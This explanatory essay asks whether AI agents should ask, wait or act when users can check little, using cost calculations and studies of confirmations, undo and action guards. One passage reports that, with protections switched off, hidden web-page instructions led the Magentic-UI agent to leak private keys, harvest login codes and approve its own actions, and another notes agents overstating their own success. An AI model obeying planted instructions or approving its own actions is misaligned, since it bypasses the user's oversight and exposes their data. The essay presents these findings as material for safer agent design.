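# Should AI agents be more cautious when the user cannot see or check what they do?

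## What a user can check, and why it varies

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or making payments, as well as answering questions. Many agents work through ordinary websites and apps, reading the screen and clicking and typing as a person would. Researchers call these computer-use agents. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven of them announced in 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Computer Use Tool and OpenAI's Operator. People now give agents errands that involve spending money, often while they are away from their desks.

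Someone might type "book me the morning flight to Denver" at a desk with the booking page open, say it in a car, or say it to a pair of smart glasses with a small display. A blind person might make the same request on a laptop with a screen reader, which is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Each time, the agent searches, picks a flight, fills in the passenger's name and arrives at the payment button, but how much the user can find out before the agent presses it varies. The table sketches a plausible version of each setting, though real products vary.

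| Detail | Desk, full screen | Car, speech only | Glasses, small display | Laptop with screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In view, beside other dates | One spoken phrase | In view | Spoken on request, repeatable |
| Departure airport | In view | One spoken word | A three-letter code | Spoken on request, repeatable |
| Fare class | In view, beside the alternatives | Two spoken words, if the summary includes them | Probably absent | Spoken on request; comparing fares takes longer |
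| Total price | In view | One spoken phrase | In view | Spoken on request, repeatable |
| Refund terms | Full text a click away | "Non-refundable", or nothing | Probably absent | Full text, at listening speed |

An error in any of these rows can cost the buyer money. The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, a page of advice for passengers, mentions people who bought a ticket for the wrong day or misspelled their own name, and it warns that the cheapest fares usually have the strictest conditions. Airlines and travel agencies must show the full price, including taxes and mandatory fees. They must also name the airline operating the flight, and the name must appear on the first screen of search results, not in a pop-up or behind a link. When an agent reads that page for the user, the user sees only the disclosures that the agent includes in its summary.

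An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or can do so only with great expense or effort. Whether buying a plane ticket is irreversible depends on the fare. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*, a passenger who decides not to travel gets the money back on a fully refundable ticket, but gets nothing on a non-refundable one if the flight runs on schedule. The buyer may also have an undo window, a period in which they can reverse the purchase. For tickets bought at least seven days before departure, the airline must either allow free cancellation for 24 hours or hold the seat at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment.

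The 24-hour rule has gaps that can easily affect an agent's booking. It does not apply if "the morning flight" means tomorrow's, or if the agent books through an online travel agency instead of the airline's own site. Even when the rule applies, the airline need not change a date or correct a name for free. A user who never learned that the agent chose Wednesday will let the 24 hours run out.

The usual safeguard before a payment is a confirmation, which asks the user to approve the payment. For high-impact actions, Liang and colleagues say designers should consider controls such as asking permission and letting the user stop the agent or go back a step. These controls depend on the user knowing what the agent is about to do. The user learns this, and can correct the agent, through the oversight channel, which might be a screen, a voice, or a few lines of text on smart glasses. A channel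 is narrow when it lets the user check few details, or check them only slowly, before the action takes effect.

### What makes a channel narrow

Sometimes users can't check a detail because it never reaches them. A two-line display might show a flight's destination, time and price but leave out the fare class and refund terms. The user can ask for these, but only after realising they are missing, and a frequent flyer is more likely to realise that than someone who books one trip a year.

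Speech has room for every detail, but it delivers them one after another. Suppose the agent reads out this summary:

"I found a flight to Denver tomorrow, Tuesday, leaving Newark at seven and landing at half past nine. The basic economy fare is two hundred dollars in total, with no carry-on bag. It is non-refundable and you cannot change it. Shall I book it now?"

That summary is 45 words long and takes 18 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking pace. Reading it silently takes about 11 seconds at 252 words a minute, the average that Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023) measured for 94 Dutch speakers in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*. The same speakers averaged 160 words a minute reading aloud and 176 to 180 talking.

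The seven seconds saved are a small part of the screen's advantage. People checking a booking page rarely read it from top to bottom. They look first for whatever worries them most, perhaps the date, then for the price, and they can look again. The listener hears "non-refundable" about 14 seconds in, after the airport, the fare and the bag, and by then has to remember the departure time to compare it with tomorrow's plans. The screen's advantage grows as the text gets longer. Six hundred words of fare conditions would take four minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, while a reader could find the relevant clause by scanning for the word "refund".

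Spoken summaries are slow partly because someone chose a pace of 150 words a minute, which is well below what most listeners can follow. Earlier studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, slightly above the average silent-reading rate of 240 to 260. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) tested 1,409 online volunteers. Each volunteer heard short clips of synthetic speech once, then picked out a word from a list of rhymes, answered a yes-or-no question or typed what they had heard. Those who got a set right moved on to a faster one. The average limit was 298 words a minute, compared with 120 to 180 for normal speech.

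Experienced screen-reader users change that setting, and some listen at 500 words a minute, as Bragg and colleagues note. At that rate the Denver summary takes under six seconds, about half the time a sighted reader needs. Many participants in the user study for *Audo-Sight* (2026), an AI system that speaks to blind and low-vision people about their surroundings, also sped up their screen readers. The evaluation measured the fastest rate at which the system could talk without leaving gaps, because users can choose a speech rate faster than the software can keep up with.

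Not all blind users can follow very fast speech. In the study by Bragg and colleagues, visually impaired volunteers averaged 301 words a minute and sighted ones 297, and fewer than half of the visually impaired volunteers used a screen reader. Visually impaired people under 45 typically had the highest rates in the study, and those over 45 the lowest. People who had used screen readers for longer also tended to listen faster, though this link was weaker among older people. The test sentences were very short, like "Bananas grow on trees." Following one of those at speed is easier than weighing a fare, a date and a refund condition together.

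Sighted volunteers who had made mistakes often complained that the test had slowed down for no reason. Bragg and colleagues interpreted this as overconfidence among people who seldom have to rely on hearing alone. If they are right, a driver who says "yes" to a spoken summary may sincerely believe they caught all of it even when they missed part.

A channel can also be narrow because the user is paying attention to something else. *Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that people who walk while using a phone look at it in "four-second bursts". Reading the Denver summary would take about three bursts, and the user would have to find the right line at the start of each. In an experiment reported in *Situationally-Induced Impairments and Disabilities* (Wobbrock, 2019), walkers took about 14% longer than seated readers to read a text and were about 10%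 less accurate on questions about it. A driver should not read at all, so the summary would have to be spoken, and listening to it would compete with the traffic for the driver's attention.

*Human I/O* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a wearable camera, a microphone and a language model to judge whether a person's eyes, hearing, voice and hands are free, each on a four-step scale from "available" to "unavailable". Someone washing a dog, for instance, has no hands free and limited use of their eyes, but can hear and speak. On 300 video clips of everyday situations, the system's ratings were right 82% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues found no clear way to map mental states such as distraction and stress to which of these channels a person can use. A driver thinking hard about a motorway junction could therefore be rated as available to listen.

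### Situational impairment and lasting disability

Researchers who study how people use computers call the driver's difficulty a situational impairment, which is a temporary limit on sight, hearing, hands or attention that comes from what a person is doing or where they are. Andrew Sears and Mark Young introduced the fuller term "situationally-induced impairments and disabilities" in 2003, but the idea is older. In 1995 Alan Newell described a soldier blinded by smoke, deafened by gunfire and clumsy in a protective suit, who would count as severely disabled by the standards of ordinary life even without a wound.

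Wobbrock distinguishes an impairment, which limits perception, movement or thought in general, from a disability, which is difficulty with a particular task. Having to watch the road is the driver's impairment, and being unable to compare two fares is the resulting disability. Wobbrock also sorts examples by how long they last, from seconds (a loud truck passing) to minutes (arms full of groceries) to decades (muscular dystrophy).

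How long a user will be unable to see the screen matters a great deal for an agent. The driver will park, perhaps in twenty minutes, and can then give a phone screen full attention. A blind user's channel won't change, so an agent that delays a booking until the user can see the page would never make it. The two users may also differ in how well they can check the same spoken summary, because the blind user may have years of practice with that channel, while the driver is not used to it.

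Some people object to using the word "disability" for both temporary and lasting limits. Wobbrock agrees that the objection has merit, since someone whose arms are full doesn't face stigma or exclusion or need legal protection. Wobbrock still defends the shared word on practical grounds, because a phone that works well in one hand serves both a person carrying a child and a person with one arm. Much of what an agent presents can likewise serve both groups. A short summary with the riskiest term near the front would help the driver and the screen-reader user, but anything that depends on the limit ending soon would help only the driver.

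*Future Directions for Situationally Induced Impairments and Disabilities Research* (Tigwell, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2020) points out that disabled people have situational impairments too, often with worse effects. For ten minutes on a loud station platform, a blind traveller may be unable to rely on hearing, the sense they are most skilled in using.

For these reasons, "narrow" describes the fit between an interface and a person, not the person. Wobbrock and colleagues argue that every interface is built on "ability assumptions", usually unstated, and that disability arises where those assumptions do not match a person's abilities. One of their examples is a university information kiosk that invites visitors to "just touch the screen", which requires raising an arm, extending a finger, seeing the target and landing on it. Designing for an average person does not solve the problem.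 The US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots in order to build a cockpit for the average one, but when the scientist Gilbert Daniels checked ten of the measurements, he found that no pilot was close to average on all ten.

In the Denver booking, the width of the channel does not follow the columns of the table. A practised screen-reader user has a wide channel on a page with proper headings and labels, because they can jump to the refund terms and hear them twice, but a narrow one on a page of unlabelled buttons. A sighted user at a large monitor also has a narrow channel if the agent works out of sight and shows only a box that reads "Complete purchase?"

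### The question, and four possible responses

Should an agent demand more before a consequential or irreversible action when the user's channel lets them check very little? "More" could mean several things, which look quite different in the Denver booking.

The agent could ask a specific question, such as whether the user means tomorrow, or ask the user to confirm the whole purchase. Both take time and attention, which a user who is driving has little of.

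The agent could prepare the booking but wait to complete it until the user can check it properly, which researchers call deferral. Tigwell and colleagues describe a small example, in which a smartwatch delays non-urgent messages when it detects that its wearer is running. Fares can rise during a delay, but if the airline offers a 24-hour hold, the agent can wait at a fixed price.

The agent could choose an action the user can undo, in this case buying a refundable ticket. A refundable ticket usually costs more, and it protects users only if they later check the booking and notice the mistake.

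Something other than the user could also do the checking. A simple program could compare the date, airport and price with what the user asked for and block the payment if they differ, or a second AI system or another person could review the booking. An approval gate is a rule or program that stops certain actions until a person or another system approves them. It needs something definite to check against, so it could not check the date if the user asked only for "the morning flight".

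Going ahead without any of these precautions also causes problems when the booking is wrong, so the choice depends on how those problems compare with the inconvenience of the precaution.

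## When to act, ask or wait: the calculation

The usual way to weigh an interruption against a mistake goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper describes LookOut, a program that examined each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something in response. LookOut then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

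LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants the calendar and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.6 if not. Asking is the best option when the probability that the user wants the calendar is between 40% and 75%. Below 40% the program should do nothing, and above 75% it should open the calendar.

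These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is focused on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. The threshold can be lower on a larger screen, where the window gets in the way less. LookOut could also work hands-free, speaking its questions and listening for answers such as "sure" or "go away".

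Screen space matters to the Denver traveller because it affects what they can check, whereas Horvitz was concerned with what a window might cover up. The traveller has already asked for a ticket, so the uncertainty is about whether this ticket is the right one, and a question is useful only if it reveals a mistake. The stakes also vary far more than in a calendar program. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's analysis to any number of possible actions and finds that a fixed probability threshold may not give the best choice when the actions differ in other ways. A 2% chance of error is tolerable in a sandwich order but worrying in a bank transfer, so it makes more sense to set the threshold as an amount of money than as a probability.

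### Pricing the options

Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Let r be the probability that the user notices the mistake and undoes it in time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is:

x = pL(1 − r)

Asking uses up c, the value of the user's time and attention. If there is an error, a confirmation exposes it with probability d, and we assume for simplicity that the user can then correct it without further loss. The errors it misses still cause a loss of (1 − d)x, so the total loss from asking is c + (1 − d)x. The total loss from waiting combines the harm from the delay, the user's time and attention for a later check on a screen, and the harm from errors which that check misses.

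These figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Asking on a screen costs $0.50 and exposes 90% of errors. Asking by speech while the user is driving costs $1 and exposes 40%. Delaying the action until the user can look at a screen costs $5.

Asking costs c and reduces the expected loss x by dx, so it beats acting when x is greater than c/d. This is the agent's caution threshold, the expected loss above which it should ask or wait instead of acting. The threshold is about $0.56 on a screen and $2.50 by speech. Waiting costs $5.50 + 0.1x and a spoken question costs $1 + 0.6x, so waiting costs less once x passes $9. An agent that can only speak should therefore act when x is below $2.50, ask when it is between $2.50 and $9, and wait when it is above $9.

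| Action | Act without asking (x) | Ask on a screen | Ask by speech | Hold for a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch order: 5% chance of a $20 mistake | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.60 | $5.60 |
| Denver ticket: 5% chance of a $200 mistake, half of them undone in time | $5.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Bank transfer: 2% chance of losing $2,000 for good | $40.00 | $4.50 | $25.00 | $9.50 |

If the user is at a desk, the agent should ask about the lunch, the ticket and the transfer. If the user is in a car, it should order the lunch, ask about the ticket and hold the transfer.

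So a narrow channel makes each question less useful, which favours acting when the stakes are low and waiting when they are high, rather than asking more questions across the board. Any action with an expected loss between $0.56 and $2.50 would justify a question on a screen but not in the car. If spoken questions exposed fewer than about 16% of errors, they would never be worth asking at these prices, and the agent should act when the expected loss is below about $6 and wait when it is higher.

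### What a question can bring to light

Asking the user to confirm a step exposes fewer errors when the agent describes its own work incorrectly. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In one case, the activity list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A user with a screen can compare the two, but one who only hears "July 4th" will approve the step, however carefully they listen.

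Asking also helps only if the user knows something the agent doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised case in which asking carries no penalty and the user is perfectly rational. An agent has code for deleting files that was written for either the old version of the user's operating system or the new one. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the agent knows which version the code was written for. Running the old code on the new version does little harm, but running the new code on the old version crashes the computer.

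If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking does worse because the user cannot see which kind of code they are approving. Garber and colleagues prove that the user could safely make every decision if the agent could tell them everything it had seen, but a narrow communication channel prevents this.

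A well-chosen question makes better use of a brief exchange than a summary does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate how much each possible question would improve the final choice, and ask only if that improvement outweighed the burden on the user. In one test, the model predicted which of three flights a person would prefer from that person's five earlier choices. Across tests that also included shopping and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. For the driver, "Do you mean tomorrow, Tuesday?" takes less time than a 45-word summary and is more likely to reveal a wrong date, though it won't reveal a wrong airport.

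The agent could also ask the user to confirm an answer before acting on it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) formally models a user who sometimes gives the wrong answer. As answers become less reliable, the best number of confirmations first rises, then falls. If one answer in ten is wrong and delay carries a small penalty, the agent should ask for confirmation once before acting.

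### Undoing depends on noticing

The calculation so far assumes mistakes are equally easy to undo in the car and at the desk. But users can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed, so a narrow channel lowers r as well as d.

Suppose an agent sends an email with a 5% chance of a $200 mistake, such as the wrong recipient, and the mail program lets the sender recall it for a short time. At a desk, the user sees the sent message and undoes 90% of mistakes, so the expected loss is $1. In a car, the user undoes only 30%, so the expected loss is $7. If the expected loss were still $1, an agent that can only speak should send the email without asking. At $7, it should ask, because asking costs $5.20 and holding the email costs about $6. Spoken checks are weak, which raises the threshold for asking to $2.50, but the mistakes the user doesn't notice raise the expected loss well above that.

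If an undo button always works but the user notices only 30% of mistakes, r is 0.3. *GoEX* (2024) proposes letting language models act first and having people evaluate the results afterwards, with undo functions and limits on the possible damage as safeguards. Because undo helps only if the user notices the mistake, this approach suits actions whose results the user will see.

Undo functions can also fail for technical reasons. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a dependable undo function needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so and protection for any work done since. The action must also have had no irreversible effects elsewhere, which rules out undoing an email once the recipient has read it.

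People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they can see its work on screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a research agent that displays its steps and its browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

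The researchers then redesigned the display. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

The type of display makes some difference. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants judged an agent's finished work correctly more often from a structured workflow than from a chat, on every task. The hardest error to catch in both formats was an omission. The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. If people miss such errors with the work in front of them, the 90% assumed for the email at a desk is probably too high.

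### When the agent misjudges the risk

The agent has to estimate p and L itself, and it may be badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model had completed a task. On 100 hard programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but the agent built on it succeeded on 22%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%.

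So Gemini estimated p at 23% when it was 78%. An agent wrong by the same factor would mistake an expected loss of nearly $7 for one of $2, and in a car it would act when it should have asked. Newer models have replaced these, and booking a flight is easier than repairing a large program, so the error in p may be much smaller for everyday errands.

Developers can reduce this overconfidence by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the work is correct. When Kaddour and colleagues did this, it fell by up to 15 percentage points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents overstate their chances of success. The confidence they stated was useful for ranking tasks by risk, but developers would have to recalibrate it against real results before treating it as a probability.

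Another option is to train agents on how their past attempts turned out. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), this training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of whether it would succeed or fail. To train agents this way on errands such as bookings, developers would need to know which past bookings were wrong, but users can't report mistakes they never noticed.

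The probability of error also builds up over a long task. If each of ten steps goes right 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Zhou and colleagues say Horvitz's approach covers only single decisions, and they calculated where to place checks in a long task to take the least time. In a simulated test with 48 people, their schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Their calculation assumes that each check reveals whether the work so far is correct, which is too optimistic when the check is a spoken summary.

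L depends on the user's circumstances, which the agent may not know. A wrong departure time might make one traveller lose an hour's sleep and another miss a job interview. LookOut let users set the utilities, or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. An errand agent could similarly ask once, on a settings page, how much it may risk without checking first.

### Users who tire of prompts

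The invented 90% figure for a check on a screen depends on the user really looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one of the permission prompts contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

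Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most such prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own money. Still, waiting for a screen is worthwhile only if the user then reads what is on it. If that later check caught only 13.6% of errors, holding the $2,000 transfer would cost just over $40, slightly more than making it without asking.

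*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in real work. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but approval of code written by people fell in the same period. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when short of time.

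If attention wears down like this, each question makes the user less attentive to the next one, an effect that c leaves out. A driver who has just approved lunch, a playlist and two text messages may say "yes" to a bank transfer without listening. That is another reason for the agent to take low-stakes actions without asking.

Asking about larger units of work may also help. Anthropic's users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Some of those users will have changed their minds rather than caught an error, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely.

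### Harm caused by delay

The calculation uses $5 as the cost of every delay, but some delays cost far more. If the Denver fare has a one-in-five chance of rising by $60 before the driver parks, the expected cost of delay is $12. Waiting then beats a spoken question only when the expected loss is above $23. If the last seat sells in the meantime, nobody can undo the delay.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how waiting went wrong in the researchers' own group, where each member had a software assistant, named Friday, that helped to schedule meetings. An early version sometimes asked its user for a decision and then waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, and one assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.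 Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The researchers solved this by having Friday plan a sequence of steps in advance. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time for a reply, ask again and only then decide. To compare sequences, Friday considered how likely the user was to reply at each moment and how the harm from waiting grew. An agent booking the Denver flight could likewise ask the driver, take the airline's 24-hour hold if no answer came, and ask again once the driver had parked.

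Agents can also avoid some delay by asking early. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that lack information and can search for it, ask for it, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. They penalised interrupting the user, the time the user spends answering, and delay separately. An agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, because the user can reply while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The flight agent could ask which day the user means while it is still comparing fares, or find the date in the user's calendar and not ask.

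Waiting is also worthwhile only if it leads to a better check. In the worked example, the $5 delay raises the share of errors exposed from 40% to 90%, but it would not raise that share for someone who always uses the agent by speech.

### Losses that fall on other people

An agent that counts only its user's losses will set L too low. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and the passenger may get no notice and have no way to correct it. They examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Forty clearly described how the system controls an agent's use of tools. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one described how people could challenge it.

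Suppose the email sent from the car contains a colleague's medical details, and a mistake would cost the colleague $1,000 on top of the sender's $200. The expected loss from sending it without asking rises from $7 to $42. Asking by speech now costs about $26 and holding the email about $10, so the agent should wait. If only the sender's losses counted, it should ask.

Even if the total includes the colleague's loss, a large enough benefit to the sender could outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* puts permission in a separate ledger, which changes only when an answer contains a verified permission. An agent that worked this way could not treat the convenience of sending the email as permission to share the details.

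## Magentic-UI and other systems that hold back irreversible actions

The calculation above starts with an action the agent already knows is risky. But an agent may click and type dozens of times to book one flight, and nearly all of those steps are harmless. Its designers need a way to pick out the few steps it should ask the user about before acting.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research agent from the pizza-order study, holds back irreversible actions with a component called the action guard. Developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead. Uploading a file always is, so the agent stops until the user approves or refuses. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask the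 user.

The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the task. Its instructions list four things to consider: the user's safety and security, how hard the action would be to undo, its effect on data and privacy, and its effect on other people. A concern about any one of these is enough to send the action to the user for approval. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, but typing an ordinary search does not. If the judge is unsure, it should ask the user.

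Most important actions on a website are done by clicking. Picking a date, opening the baggage rules and paying for the Denver ticket are all clicks, so the labels do little to distinguish them and the judge makes most of the decisions.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent's safety with 24 scenarios, which included requests to read private files, fake browser updates and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI systems. None caused damage under the default settings. When the researchers switched off the protections, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private keys, search email for one-time login codes and log into its own control page to approve its own actions.

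The action guard was only one of the protections. The user also approved the agent's plan, and the agent ran in a sealed environment without access to the user's files or logged-in accounts. In many scenarios the agent consulted the user because it had drawn up a new plan, and in some the sealed environment held nothing worth stealing. The results therefore don't show how often the guard on its own misses a risky click or stops a harmless one. The scenarios also tested dangerous requests and attacks, not honest mistakes such as a wrong date.

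Twelve people tried the agent on the same three tasks as in the pizza-order study. Six thought adding an item to a cart didn't need their approval, while four said payment was worth approving. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. A driver who hears one wrong detail in a summary would also want a third option, because a plain "no" doesn't tell the agent what to change.

### Four actions that are partly reversible

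Fixed labels cause trouble when an action can be undone in one situation but not in another.

Gmail's "undo send" button works by holding an email back for up to 30 seconds. An agent that speaks at 150 words a minute needs ten seconds to read out a 25-word report of what it sent and to whom, so if Gmail is set to hold emails for ten seconds, the time to undo runs out just as the report ends. If the user is driving, the agent could instead schedule the email for after the drive, which gives the user far longer to cancel it. Once somebody has read the email, a second one can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a medical diagnosis.

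A refundable ticket is only partly reversible, because the refund returns the money but not the seat. If the fare has gone up by $60 before the user notices the wrong date, correcting the mistake costs $60. Refundable tickets also cost more to begin with. If the agent buys one now and the user checks it on a screen after parking, that check exposes the same errors as holding the booking until then. So if the fare doesn't change, the better choice depends on whether refundability costs less than the delay. At the earlier prices, a delay costs $5, or $12 if the fare might rise, so paying $10 extra for a refundable ticket makes sense only in the second case. The extra charge is often far more than $10.

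Deleting a file is reversible only while a backup exists. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and an agent reports only "I've tidied the folder," the user may not notice that a tax receipt is missing until eight months later, when it can no longer be recovered.

An agent can quickly cancel a calendar invitation, but colleagues who have read "Redundancy planning" in the title will remember it, and one may have turned down another meeting to attend. If the agent saves the invitation as a draft, colleagues won't see it until the user has checked it.

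Course slides from UT Austin sort actions by their impact. Reversible shared work, such as a draft, requires only a notification. An email with real consequences needs a person to approve that exact email, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. This may suit a company's servers, but it requires stricter approval for deleting a backed-up file than for emailing someone's diagnosis.

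Reversibility makes more sense as r, the chance that the user notices a mistake and undoes it in time. That chance is lower in a car than at a desk. The six people who thought cart approvals unnecessary were probably right about desk use, where the cart appears on the screen before payment. A driver never sees the cart, so they may not notice an extra pizza until it arrives.

### A budget for harmful steps

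*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces labels with a risk score for an agent that operates a phone. Before each tap, swipe or text entry, a trained model called the Guardian scores the risk from 0 to 1, based on the user's instruction, the screen, the recent steps and the proposed action. The agent carries out any step that scores at or below a threshold. For steps above it, a second model called the Diagnostician can abort the task, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider.

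The user sets a harm budget, such as 5%, and a statistical method called conformal risk control turns the budget into a threshold. The method needs a collection of past steps already labelled harmful or harmless. Let n be the number of labelled steps, α the budget, and H(t) the number of harmful steps that score at or below a threshold t. The method picks the highest t for which:

(H(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

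With 999 labelled steps and a 5% budget, the threshold can let through at most 49 harmful ones. The calculation also includes the next step, whose label is unknown, and counts it as a harmful step that gets through, which makes 50 out of 1,000. If that step comes from the same mix as the labelled ones, the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most 5%. This holds even if the Guardian's scores are poor, because poor scores lower the threshold and make the system stop more steps.

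The guarantee weakens when the mix changes, for instance after the user installs a new app. Feng and colleagues can give more weight to labelled steps from the apps a person uses, but they don't claim this fully restores the guarantee.

The budget also counts a wrong $20 lunch and a lost $2,000 transfer as one harmful step each. Conformal risk control can use the size of a loss instead of a count, as long as the loss has an upper limit, so a designer could set the budget in dollars.

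In one test with a 5% budget, 2.42% of steps were harmful and went ahead, and the agent carried out about 90% of all steps without the Diagnostician. In a second test, which compared two versions of the Diagnostician, the harmful share was 5.67%, above the budget, and the agent carried out more of its steps, about 93%. This is probably because the Diagnostician released some steps that the Guardian had stopped. The formula covers only what the Guardian lets through, so harm from released steps comes on top of the budget.

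Feng and colleagues also ran the system on 150 deliberately dangerous tasks. Harmful steps that went ahead made up 4.37% of all steps, compared with 3.58% for the same phone agent without protection. However, the protected agent carried out 80% of its steps and the unprotected one 44%. Of the steps carried out, 5.3% were harmful with protection and 6.4% without. The researchers call the share of steps carried out "goal achievement", though it doesn't measure whether the agent finished the task. They did measure that on 20 ordinary tasks, where the protected agent finished eight and the unprotected one six, but 20 tasks are too few to show a difference between them.

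It is also unclear how often the system would bother a user. On 150 harmless tasks, the Diagnostician intervened at only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a separate public benchmark, the system caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

### Checking the steps that change data

In *SABER*, Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler distinction, between steps that change data, such as cancelling a booking, and steps that only look something up. They studied AI agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and compared the number of data-changing steps in each run with the number in the correct solution. Each extra or missing data-changing step cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% in the airline tasks and by 55% to 92% in the shop tasks, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract attaches these figures to the wrong domains.)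 An extra or missing look-up cut the odds by 19% at most.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 0.16 to 1, a success rate of about 14%.

Some of this effect arises because the benchmark grades a run largely by whether the database ends up in the right state, and a look-up doesn't alter the database. The count also ignores what a step contains, so an agent that books one flight for the wrong day has still made the right number of changes. The figures are a good reason to concentrate checks on steps that change data, but they don't give a value of p for the Denver booking.

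Such steps made up 14% to 18% of the total, so a system that asks about all of them interrupts roughly one turn in six. When one comes up in SABER, a helper model reminds the agent of the relevant rules, then describes the step in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. In the paper's example, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline doesn't allow, and the agent decides to cancel the booking instead. The agent tells the customer this before cancelling, and the customer tells it to leave the booking alone.

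The researchers tried the two measures separately and together with the model Qwen3-Thinking. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the agent completed 58% with neither measure, 68% with reminders, 69% with confirmations and 79% with both. On the shop tasks, either measure alone raised the rate from 67% to about 81%, and both together raised it to 78%.

The reminders matter for a driver because they require no action from the user. The gain from confirmations is harder to apply to a car because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, played the customer. It received each confirmation as text and could not be distracted by traffic. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are less varied than real ones.

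SABER also skips a second confirmation once the user has answered, which prevents endless prompts. But if a driver says "no, Tuesday" and the agent hears "no, Thursday", it books Thursday without checking again.

### Whether the user asked for it

All of these methods judge an action mainly by what it would do. *Same Action, Different Justification*, a 2026 benchmark paper, studies pairs of actions with the same tool, target and details, where the user authorised only one of the two. For example, an agent might make the same $200 payment because the traveller asked for a ticket or because it followed an instruction to buy one that was planted in a web page.

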